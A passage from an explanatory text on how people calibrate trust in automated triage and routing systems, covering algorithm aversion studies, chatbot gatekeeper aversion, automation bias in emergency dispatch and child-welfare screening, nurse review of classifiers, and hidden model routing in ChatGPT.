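This is a problem for triage because false alarms are the errors that users notice. If the classifier in the example has given someone three emergency flags, there is a 77% chance that all three were false alarms. With a worthless tool that flagged people at random, the chance would be 94%. Three false alarms are only about 1.2 times as likely with the worthless tool, so they are a very weak reason to ignore the fourth flag. The ratio was the same for ten correct "not urgent" labels in the previous section. A user's experience can make a good classifier look unreliable when it raises the alarm and reliable when it doesn't, which is roughly the opposite of what a patient needs to believe.

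People may forgive a false alarm more easily if they understand why a careful system produces so many. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test this directly. Their participants made numerical forecasts in which guessing too high was no worse than guessing too low.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, read some advice and then estimated again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's estimates.

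Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. They found it again when people forecast how popular songs would be and whether one person would find another attractive. When they asked researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected aversion to the algorithm's advice.

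The two sets of findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, but those who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human, as Logg and colleagues point out. In Logg's later experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of someone else's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

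People can also prefer an algorithm to human advisers and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues cite research showing that people should generally move their estimates about halfway towards the advice of one randomly chosen person. In their own study, participants moved less than halfway towards the average of 415 people's estimates, even though that average deserved more weight than any one person's estimate.

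A 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment (reported by MIT Sloan). Jackson Lu, who co-wrote it, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that aversion appears if either condition fails. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found a small average aversion (a standardised difference of −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would rank at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context and often on how researchers study it.

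On this account, patients should be hard to persuade, since most people think of their own illness as personal. Yet 78% of participants in the 2022 trial by Kopka and colleagues deferred to an app they knew nothing about. The conditions favoured the app, because participants were judging someone else's rash, had never seen the app make a mistake, and had no human adviser to turn to instead. A patient judging her own chest pain after two false alarms from the app, with a nurse available by phone, could easily react differently.

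### A first stage that may fail

Many services make people go through a chatbot, a form or a call handler before they reach someone who can solve the problem. Researchers who study queues call this first stage a *gatekeeper*. *Gatekeeper aversion* is reluctance to enter a first stage that may fail and pass one on to a second. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, describe experiments that separate this reluctance from dislike of algorithms. They published a journal version as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*

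In their model, a customer chooses between a live agent and a chatbot. Customers who choose the agent wait in line, and the agent then always solves the problem. Customers who choose the chatbot start at once, and it solves the problem with probability *p*. If it fails, they join the line for an agent.

Suppose that each stage takes 20 seconds. The agent then takes 40 seconds, 20 in line and 20 in conversation. The chatbot always takes the first 20 seconds and adds another 40 if it fails, so on average it takes:

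20 + (1 − *p*) × 40 seconds

The two are equally quick when *p* is 0.5. At 0.75 the chatbot takes 30 seconds on average, and at 0.25 it takes 50. In general, trying the chatbot saves time on average if *p* is greater than the length of the chat divided by the total time with an agent, including the wait.

### Transfers, risk and algorithms

Customers might avoid the chatbot for three reasons, even when it would save them time on average. They might dislike having their service split into stages (*transfer aversion*), dislike not knowing how long it will take (*risk aversion*), or dislike dealing with a machine (*algorithm aversion*). Kagan and colleagues separated these by giving different participants three versions of the same choice:

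| Version | What participants chose between | What could put them off the two-stage channel |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, no uncertainty | Two unnamed channels, one of which always has two service stages | Transfers |
| No labels | Two unnamed channels, one of which has a second service stage only if the first fails | Transfers and risk |
| Labels | The same two channels, named "live agent" and "chatbot" | Transfers, risk and the algorithm |

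Average times were the same in all three versions, so a difference between the first two would show risk aversion and a difference between the last two would show algorithm aversion.

The researchers recruited 771 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and 597 of them passed all the checks. Each chose between the chatbot and the agent 33 times, in three sets of 11. One set varied the chatbot's success rate from 25% to 75%, another varied how long the chat took, and the third varied the wait after a failure. In each set, the agent was quicker on average in five choices, the chatbot in five, and they tied in one. Someone who cared only about average time would choose the chatbot about 5.5 times out of 11.

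Participants received a fixed payment after waiting through three of their own choices in real time. The researchers picked these choices at random, one from each set, so a slow choice could make participants wait longer. Stages averaged 20 seconds for some participants and were twice as long for others.

Even without labels or uncertainty, participants chose the two-stage channel only 4.47 times out of 11 with the short stages and 4.32 times with the long ones. The working paper attributes these figures to the other channel, but its conclusion makes sense only if this is an error. Uncertainty reduced these numbers further. The labels made no detectable difference with short stages and caused a modest drop with long ones. Where the two-stage channel would have saved time, the share of people choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if everyone had minimised their average time.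 The labels accounted for at most about 10 of those points.

In two preliminary tests, Kagan and colleagues made the human and the chatbot equally good and equally slow. In one, 56 of 113 participants chose the human, and in the other, 49 of 100 did. These participants showed no general dislike of chatbots, but they saw only labels on a screen, which may not provoke much dislike. In a further experiment, research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, and participants chose the chatbot 7 percentage points less often than with labels alone. In another version, participants held down a button while the agent served them but pressed a series of keys for the chatbot, and they chose the chatbot 10 points less often. That result is harder to interpret because some people might prefer holding a button.

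Gatekeeper aversion would apply equally to a human first stage, such as a receptionist or an NHS 111 call handler, so replacing a chatbot with a person who solved no more problems would still put many callers off.

The participants may not have been making a mistake. They knew the chatbot's success rate, so they weren't undertrusting it. A chatbot that succeeds 75% of the time takes 30 seconds on average, but 60 seconds in one case out of four, while the agent never takes more than 40. If each stage lasted 20 minutes and the caller needed an answer before a pharmacy closed in 50 minutes, the agent would be the better choice, despite being slower on average, because it would always answer in time.

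### When refusing the chatbot is correct

Kagan and colleagues also asked 400 people about a recent experience with customer service. Between 77% and 79% of those who had used a chatbot got through in under a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who had used a live agent. But chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while live agents resolved about 79% to 87%.

With stages of 20 seconds, a chatbot that resolved 34% to 42% of requests would take 43 to 46 seconds on average, longer than the agent's 40, so a customer who refused it would save time. These figures assume that the agents resolved every request, which they didn't. If the customers whom an agent failed had to wait and talk to an agent once more, the agent would take 45 to 48 seconds on average. The chatbot would then match the agent only with the most favourable combination of these figures, and would otherwise be slower.

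Real waits are often much longer than 20 seconds, which can make even a poor chatbot worth trying. A chatbot with a 40% success rate saves time on average if the chat takes less than 40% as long as waiting for and talking to an agent. If the agent would take 30 minutes, including the wait, trying a five-minute chat first saves seven minutes on average. If the agent would take only ten minutes, it adds one minute on average.

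Customers also often know something about their own chance of success. An average success rate of 40% includes easy cases, such as forgotten passwords. A woman whose replacement parcel has also arrived smashed can guess that the chatbot has no standard answer for her problem. If her chance is 10%, a five-minute chat saves her time on average only if reaching and talking to an agent would take more than 50 minutes. If an agent would take less time than that, refusing the chat is sensible, and the company would be wrong to record it as distrust of AI.

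The survey figures are too rough to decide any particular case. They rely on people's memories, and people probably took different kinds of problem to chatbots and to agents. The working paper dates from April 2025, and chatbots have improved since. A customer who gave up on them after a few failures at that time may now be undertrusting a better one. She could find out without much trouble by trying a new one with a problem that isn't urgent.

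### Suspicion of cost-cutting

People can also object to a bot because of why they think the company installed it. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) compared service from bots and humans in laboratory and field settings. People rated the service lower when a bot provided it, even if it was identical. The researchers attribute this to customers' belief that companies automate to cut costs at their expense.

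The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes research in settings that included coffee shops, online hotel booking and phone service providers. In some cases, the researchers told participants that their chatbot was human. Participants' ratings depended on what they believed they were dealing with, so quality alone can't explain the ratings.

The customers' suspicion was often reasonable. Kagan and colleagues say that companies introduced customer service chatbots because of staffing costs. But that purpose doesn't always conflict with the customer's, since both benefit if a bot quickly resets a forgotten password. A customer who is owed a refund should be more suspicious of a route that ends his claim than of one that passes it to a person.

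Castelo and colleagues found that the lower ratings disappeared when companies shared the savings with customers through discounts, and reversed when the bot was clearly better than a human, for example when it was much faster and still answered every question. Castelo advised companies that couldn't afford a good bot to consider waiting, since many bots at the time often just transferred customers to a human.

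These experiments measured satisfaction, not reliance. A discount may make people happier with a bot without improving its answers or how well their trust matches its accuracy.

### Telling the software less

Distrust can affect the route before the classifier assigns it. In a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of simulated symptoms, either an unusual headache or a flu-like illness. Participants believed that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read their report. The researchers assessed how useful the reports were for judging urgency.

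Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about a tenth fewer than the 255.6 in reports for the doctor, according to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). The university states that the chatbot reports were also measurably less suitable for judging urgency, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the difference. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

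A difference of 27 characters is enough to leave out "I take methotrexate weekly". Methotrexate suppresses the immune system, so those words could change the right route for someone with a fever. But the missing characters could equally have been a greeting, so the drop in suitability matters more than the drop in length.

Kunde suggests that many people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about them. Psychologists call this worry *uniqueness neglect*. The university's announcement also cites doubts about the software's ability and concerns about privacy. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison of the two groups doesn't show why people wrote worse reports for a chatbot.

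When people leave out information because they doubt the software, its routes become less reliable for them. In the earlier example, 8 of 20 people with an emergency left out something important, and the software flagged about 15 of the 20. If distrust leads four more to leave something important out, the software flags about 13. Some of the patients it misses may later conclude that they were right to doubt it.

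Participants in the *Nature Health* study weren't seeking care, and a patient frightened about a real illness might write more. Incomplete reports also have causes other than distrust, since many people in the trial by Bean and colleagues probably didn't know which details mattered.

A patient is safest writing to the software as she would to a doctor, then questioning the route afterwards if she has reason to. The Würzburg team recommends that developers show users examples of good descriptions and make the software ask for missing details. Both measures would also help users who trust the software, so a service could adopt them without first finding out who distrusts it.

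### Showing waiting times and admitting failure

Kagan and colleagues tested two remedies on another 539 recruits, of whom 427 passed the checks. In one version, participants also saw the average total time for each channel. This raised the share choosing the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when the stages were long, but made no detectable difference when they were short.

Participants could have calculated the average times from the numbers they already had, so the effect suggests that some had refused the chatbot because they hadn't done the calculation, not because they would spend longer to avoid a transfer. But an average can also hide a risk that people care about. For a chatbot that usually takes 20 minutes, a fairer display would also show that one in four customers will need an hour.

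The other remedy is for a chatbot to tell users when it can't help. The chatbot in the main experiment did this, while the one in the new version always suggested a solution, which could be wrong. People chose the first chatbot more often than the second when the stages were short, but not when they were long. Both versions took the same time, so the difference measures people's dislike of wrong answers, not the time those answers waste.

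In a real service, a chatbot that reports failure at once would also save time. Suppose customers need an extra 20 seconds to discover that a solution doesn't work. The chatbot then takes 20 + (1 − *p*) × 60 seconds on average, and it must succeed 67% of the time to match the agent, compared with 50% if it reports failure at once. In medical triage the benefit could be much larger. A tool that can't assess babies should pass the parent to a nurse, since a "routine" label might lead the parent to keep a sick baby at home.

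Admitting limits is a better remedy than a reassuring slogan because it teaches users which requests the software can handle, which improves resolution. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), researchers have also tried describing an algorithm as taking individual characteristics into account. That description would be misleading for a triage classifier that uses only symptoms, age and sex.

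### Faster transfer after a failure

A service can also shorten the wait after a failed chat. If that wait is 10 seconds instead of 20, the chatbot takes 20 + (1 − *p*) × 30 seconds on average. It then takes as long as the agent at a success rate of 33%, just below the lowest rate in the survey. Halving the wait could therefore make it sensible to try a chatbot that customers would otherwise be right to refuse.

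Kagan and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which customers whom the chatbot had failed waited 10% less than those who went straight to an agent. They estimated that this could reduce staffing costs by at most 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how good the chatbot was. Adding waiting times and honest admissions of failure raised the maximum to 19.7%. These figures come from a model based on people's choices in the experiments, and a real call centre might not achieve them.

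Giving chatbot users priority makes someone else wait longer. This may be acceptable for late parcels, but a medical service shouldn't move a caller ahead of someone sicker as a reward for using its chatbot. It could instead let people keep their place in line while they try the chatbot. In the example, the 20-second chat would fit into the 20-second wait, so a customer would need 20 seconds if the chatbot succeeded and 40 if it failed, and would never lose time by trying the chatbot. Nobody else would wait longer, though some people would still dislike the transfer.

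### Letting people adjust the answer

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' results on a maths test, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

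In a later experiment with 816 participants, the size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on how many people chose the model. The share who chose it was 47% when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could move them by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by only 2. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

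Letting people make larger changes worked less well. In another experiment, participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. Most (77%) chose the model, but the group was no more accurate than the one that couldn't change anything, partly because people made large changes to forecasts that were better left alone.

Small adjustments are difficult to allow in triage, where there may be only four or five routes. Even the smallest could move someone from the emergency department to an appointment in two days. Letting patients lower their own urgency would be dangerous for the same reasons as any other exception to an emergency flag. A service could more safely let them choose between two clinics or appointment times, or request a more urgent route that a nurse then checks.

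The experiments also suggest how a service could misuse the remedy. If a 2-percentile adjustment wins almost as much acceptance as a 10-percentile one, it might get customers to accept a bad classifier by offering control that makes no real difference. Dietvorst's participants benefited from accepting the model because it predicted better than they did.

Letting patients correct the information behind the route is more promising. A patient who sees that the software has recorded "no regular medication" can fix the entry and get a new route, which gives her some control and the classifier better information. None of these experiments tested this, and it wouldn't win over everyone. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm, and that many didn't change their minds when they learned relevant facts about the algorithm. A legal right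 to a human agent would give patients who still prefer a human another way to get help, although they might have to wait longer for it.

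## Staff who can overrule the classifier

Services often respond to distrust of their software by promising that staff check its decisions. If the classifier misses a patient's emergency, the check helps only if the staff member notices the mistake. In the studies below, some staff noticed wrong routes, but others followed them, and some ignored correct alerts.

### Automation bias and complacency

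*Complacency* is watching automation less closely than it needs. *Automation bias* is following its advice despite available evidence that the advice is wrong. Researchers usually treated the two as separate problems until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A receptionist who approves routes while answering the phone is in that position.

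*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a nurse leaves a breathless patient in the ordinary queue because the request has no red flag. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation without considering information that contradicts it. A nurse makes this error if she follows a recommendation to send an ambulance for a symptom that the patient's notes already explain.

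Staff might understandably become complacent about "not urgent" labels, since only 1 in 393 was wrong in the example of 1,000 contacts. A nurse who reviewed 150 of these labels a day and caught every error would find a missed emergency only about once every two or three days.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description so that the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. In 2018 and 2019 it processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests. The software detected 85.0% of these, and the dispatchers recognised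 77.5%.

The researchers randomly chose which alerts dispatchers saw. Among confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. Chance could explain the difference. In both groups, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 1.7 minutes into the call.

These two rates are not comparable with the overall 77.5%, because the trial counted only arrests that the software had flagged, and those were probably easier for dispatchers to recognise too. Counting only flagged arrests also left the alerts little room to help, since dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of them. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, the improvement would have been smaller than the 10 percentage points that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect.

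Still, in 22 calls a dispatcher had a correct alert on the main screen but didn't recognise the arrest. Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, since only 17.8% of them were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. The software also gave no explanation of how it reached its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out.

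On balance, the dispatchers seem to have trusted the alerts too little, and Blomberg and colleagues regretted not having trained them more. The researchers calculated that following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests across both groups and added 1,519 full cardiac-arrest responses for people who didn't need them. That is about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest, so doing so would have been worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless response. Most people would probably say it is, although each full response includes a vehicle with a physician on board, which another patient may need, and recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives.

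### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The opposite danger is that staff follow software when it is wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested this after introducing a risk score at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The software scored each report from 1 to 20 and labelled some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

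The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into the score calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those where the corrected score would not have justified it. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong label, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

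Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

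The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired since the launch might not do as well.

This doesn't mean that the workers detected the fault. They may have judged each case from the call and the records, and their decisions may have resembled the corrected score because the software used many of the same records. The corrected score is also only a prediction, and some families with a wrong mandatory label may have needed an investigation because of something the caller said.

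The study is more reassuring about children the software overlooked than about families it wrongly flagged. An investigation is a restrictive route for a parent, and a human check that lets through 57% of the wrong labels is weak protection against it.

### Newer trials

Both systems are now old, and the few later trials are more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review, classed five studies as dispatch support, only one of which was a randomised trial.

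*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied dispatchers at two Swedish centres who had to choose which of several waiting patients would get the next free ambulance. A nurse had already judged that none of the patients needed lights and sirens. In half of these situations, chosen at random, software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk and showed a confidence level of high or low. Dispatchers then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, whether or not the software was used.

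The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst or tied for worst. Dispatchers with the software chose correctly in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% for those without it, or about one more correct choice for every 17 situations. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the sample was smaller than planned and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

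*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), one of two newer trials in child protection, studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

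*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score in a more obvious way. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer injuries are stronger evidence than fewer reports, because moving a child to foster care may itself reduce reports.

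These trials compare staff who have software with staff who don't, which helps a hospital or county decide whether to buy a tool. A user who hears that a human reviews the software's decisions needs to know how software with a reviewer compares with software alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate this statistically, because the law and practical constraints ruled out making decisions from the score alone. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done without them.

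### Triage nurses in emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues studied three emergency departments in one US health system before and after the departments introduced AI triage advice. The software predicts whether a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. Within seconds, it recommends one of five urgency levels, with a plain-language explanation. The nurse can accept the level or choose another.

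*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses were more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care when they used the software. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median stay in the departments also fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and attributes nearly 16 of those 19 minutes to the software after allowing for other differences. Some members of Levin and Steinhart's team work for the medical companies Danaher and Radiometer.

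The shorter stays coincided with a large change in how nurses classified patients. The two least urgent levels, which often lead to a fast-track area, rose from 23.9% to 35.4% of visits. The middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, so the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Patients benefit from this change if the nurses and the software are right about who can safely take the fast track. Shorter stays don't show whether they were right, or whether nurses corrected the software's mistakes or just accepted most of its advice. The departments also introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, without randomisation, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

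A study at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, comes closer to measuring what a nurse adds to software. More than 500 nurses at seven hospitals predicted which patients would need admission, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Epocrates reports that across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the software 85.4%, and that combining the two did no better than the software alone.

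This result is disappointing for anyone who counts on human review, because the nurses had the patients in front of them. They may have noticed little that wasn't already in the data the software used. But the result comes from combining two predictions of admission in a formula. It doesn't show how much nurses would help if they could step in when something looked badly wrong, and a patient's need for admission is different from their need for urgent care.

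### Why the results differ

False alarms probably explain much of the difference between Copenhagen and Sweden. More than four out of five alerts in Copenhagen were wrong, and a dispatcher who believed a wrong one sent an ambulance and a physician to someone who didn't need both. In Sweden, one of the waiting patients was going to get the ambulance anyway, so following the software's advice could send it to the wrong patient but didn't use an extra one.

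Staff also need information that the software lacks or has wrong. Allegheny's call workers had the call itself and the correct records. The teams that Grimon and Mills studied also knew things that weren't in the score and could discuss them with colleagues.

Time pressure also matters, but its effect is harder to predict. Morning meetings allow time for discussion, while a dispatcher has seconds. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on software. Yet Copenhagen's dispatchers, who were also under heavy time pressure, seem to have relied on it too little. Perhaps people in a hurry do what they usually do, and these dispatchers were used to judging calls by ear.

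De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that automation bias decreases when people have to account for their decisions. That should help if staff have to justify accepting a route as well as changing it, but many services require a reason only for changes. In Allegheny, a worker needed approval to leave a "mandatory" case alone but not to investigate it. If she got approval and the child then came to harm, she would have to explain why she had gone against the score, whereas a worker who followed the score could cite it as her reason. Copenhagen's dispatchers had the opposite incentive, since ignoring an alert took no effort and acting on it meant sending two vehicles at once.

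When a form already contains the software's answer, as in PATCHS, agreeing is the easiest choice. If changing a route takes more work than accepting it, staff may rarely use their power to override, as happened in Polish job centres, where clerks could change the profiles given to unemployed people but seldom did.

These explanations are plausible but not established. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

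### A reviewer who sees only the score

Suppose a nurse reviews the 786 people labelled "not urgent" in the example, but sees only their scores. The service set its threshold at 0.02, which is right if a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a needless escalation. If the scores are accurate and the nurse agrees with that ratio, she has no reason to change any label, because everyone on her list has less than a 2% chance of an emergency.

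She could change some labels anyway. The table compares her with a nurse who phones all 786 people, recognises half of the missed emergencies and needlessly escalates 5% of the others. It measures benefits in needless escalations avoided, and catching an emergency counts as 49 of them.

| What the reviewer does | Missed emergencies caught | Needless escalations | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees scores, confirms every label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
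| Sees scores, escalates 5% at random | 0.1 | 39 | −34 |
| Sees scores, escalates the 40 highest | At most 0.8 | At least 39 | At most 0 |
| Phones everyone and asks new questions | 1 | 39 | +10 |

The last three reviewers escalate about the same number of people, but only the one with new information helps. The others can't commit automation bias in the strict sense, because they have no contrary evidence to overlook. A nurse who sees only scores might still notice a breakdown, for example if every score that morning was zero. Otherwise, she can only apply a different threshold, which the software could do without her.

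Phoning all 786 people, however, would take 39 to 66 hours at three to five minutes each, which is how long triage nurses have to assess a patient according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. The nurse would do better to phone only the 148 people who scored between 0.005 and 0.02, which would take 7 to 12 hours. If she was equally good at spotting emergencies in this group, the net benefit would rise from about 10 to about 17. She would catch half an emergency on average instead of one, but would needlessly escalate about 7 people instead of 39. She can use the score to choose whom to call, then combine it with what she learns on the phone.

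### What "a human reviews the decision" tells the user

Users learn very little just from being told that staff can overrule the classifier. This could describe a nurse who phones patients or a receptionist who clicks "accept" 300 times a day. It could also describe a service whose staff check only the emergency flags. Those checks can spare people a needless trip to hospital, but they can't help anyone wrongly labelled "not urgent", because nobody reviews those cases.

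Users can often tell from how their case is handled whether someone has reconsidered it. If a nurse rings and asks about medication that the form left out, the user has good evidence that someone is making a fresh judgement. If the same label comes back a minute later marked "reviewed by our team", the user should assume that the reviewer had no new information, and shouldn't count the review as a second opinion.

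Even a good review may not change what a user should do. The odds that the woman with a fever and an immune-suppressing drug had an emergency were 1 to 39. Suppose a nurse phones her and confirms the label, but the drug never comes up. If the nurse catches half of the missed emergencies and correctly passes 95% of other cases, the confirmation roughly halves the odds, to 1 to 74. Under the rule for deference, the woman should seek care at odds of 1 to 100 or higher, so she should still seek it.

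She should therefore ask whether the reviewer knew about the drug, and mention it if not. If the reviewer knew, understood why it mattered and still judged that the woman could wait, she has much better grounds for staying at home. If the reviewer says they can't see medical records, or can't change the priority, the woman knows she needs to speak to somebody else.

A service could make its promise that staff can overrule the classifier more informative by publishing how often staff change a route in each direction and how often those changes turn out to be right. Like the share of advice followed, the share of routes changed doesn't show whether staff were right.

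## Routing the user cannot see

A woman who is told her request is "not urgent" can phone a nurse, mention her medication or ask who reviewed her case. If the service routes her request without telling her, she may not know there is anything to question. Her trust in the service then depends little on how well it routes people.

### What a person needs to calibrate trust

A person can match her trust to a system's performance only if she knows that it made a decision, what it decided and how the decision turned out. She also needs an alternative, or she can't act on what she learns.

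When people don't know a decision was made, they credit or blame the wrong thing for its effects. Suppose a customer chooses a chat model that is right on 90% of her questions, but the service quietly sends a fifth of her messages to a cheaper model that is right on 70%. If she checks every answer, she finds that 86% are right and attributes this to the model she chose. Her trust matches the overall record, but it is 16 points too high for the cheaper model's answers and 4 points too low for the others. Despite all her checking, her trust has lost its resolution, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between answers of different reliability. Labeling each answer with the model that produced it would restore that resolution.

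A person also needs to know what the software decided, not just that it made a decision. In the example of 1,000 contacts, learning either label would change her estimate of her risk. If the service tells her only that it has "prioritised" her request, her estimate stays at the initial 2%. A caller who hears that an ambulance is on its way learns just as little if the dispatcher doesn't mention the eight calls ahead of hers.

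Someone can know all this and still have no alternative. The benefit claimant whose payments stop until somebody reviews her claim may have well-calibrated trust, but it doesn't change what happens to her.

Hiding a route has much the same effect as removing the alternative, since users can't decline a route they don't know about. They then depend on the system rather than choosing to rely on it. They can still leave the service altogether, but that is a crude way to avoid a single routing decision.

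### Why under-triage stays hidden

If a patient stays at home because of a wrong "not urgent" label, nobody examines her. She may recover anyway and conclude that the advice was good. If she gets worse, she may assume that her illness changed after she filled in the form.

Outside medicine, the error can be even harder to detect. A man who waits three days for a reply about a missing refund doesn't know that the priority desk would have replied within an hour. A chat user who gets a poor answer from a weaker model never sees the answer the stronger one would have given.

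The service may not notice either. Suppose a manager judges the classifier in the example by reported errors, and people report every needless escalation but no missed emergencies. Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 cuts reported errors from 196 to 98 but increases missed emergencies from 2 to 5. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless escalation, total harm rises from 294 units to 343, even though the manager sees reported errors halve.

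The service would have to follow up people it had labelled "not urgent" to find the emergencies it missed. At a rate of 1 in 393, it would need to contact hundreds of them to expect to find one, which a service can do but a single user can't.

### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's long menu of models with GPT-5, which was several models behind a router. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the router sent each request either to a fast, cheap model or to a *reasoning model*, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu a "very confusing mess", and routing also saves a company the expense of using its strongest model for easy questions.

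Many users thought GPT-5 was one model, so they blamed the model when an answer was bad. OpenAI later said it had fixed buggy routing. Some users who decided GPT-5 was a disappointing model may therefore have been judging its router.

OpenAI gave back some of the control that users had complained of losing. It restored an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users, and The Decoder reported that people could now choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Users who knew to hover over the button for regenerating an answer could also see which model the router had picked and choose something else.

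### Messages that moved without notice

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. The announcement didn't mention whether ChatGPT would tell the user about the switch.

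Later that month, users discovered that individual messages were going to models they hadn't chosen. According to The Decoder, they identified one destination as "gpt-5-chat-safety", and a technical review by a user named Lex suggested that even harmless emotional or personal messages often went there, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that people who paid for a particular model were especially angry. They couldn't turn the switching off, and it was hard to tell when it had happened.

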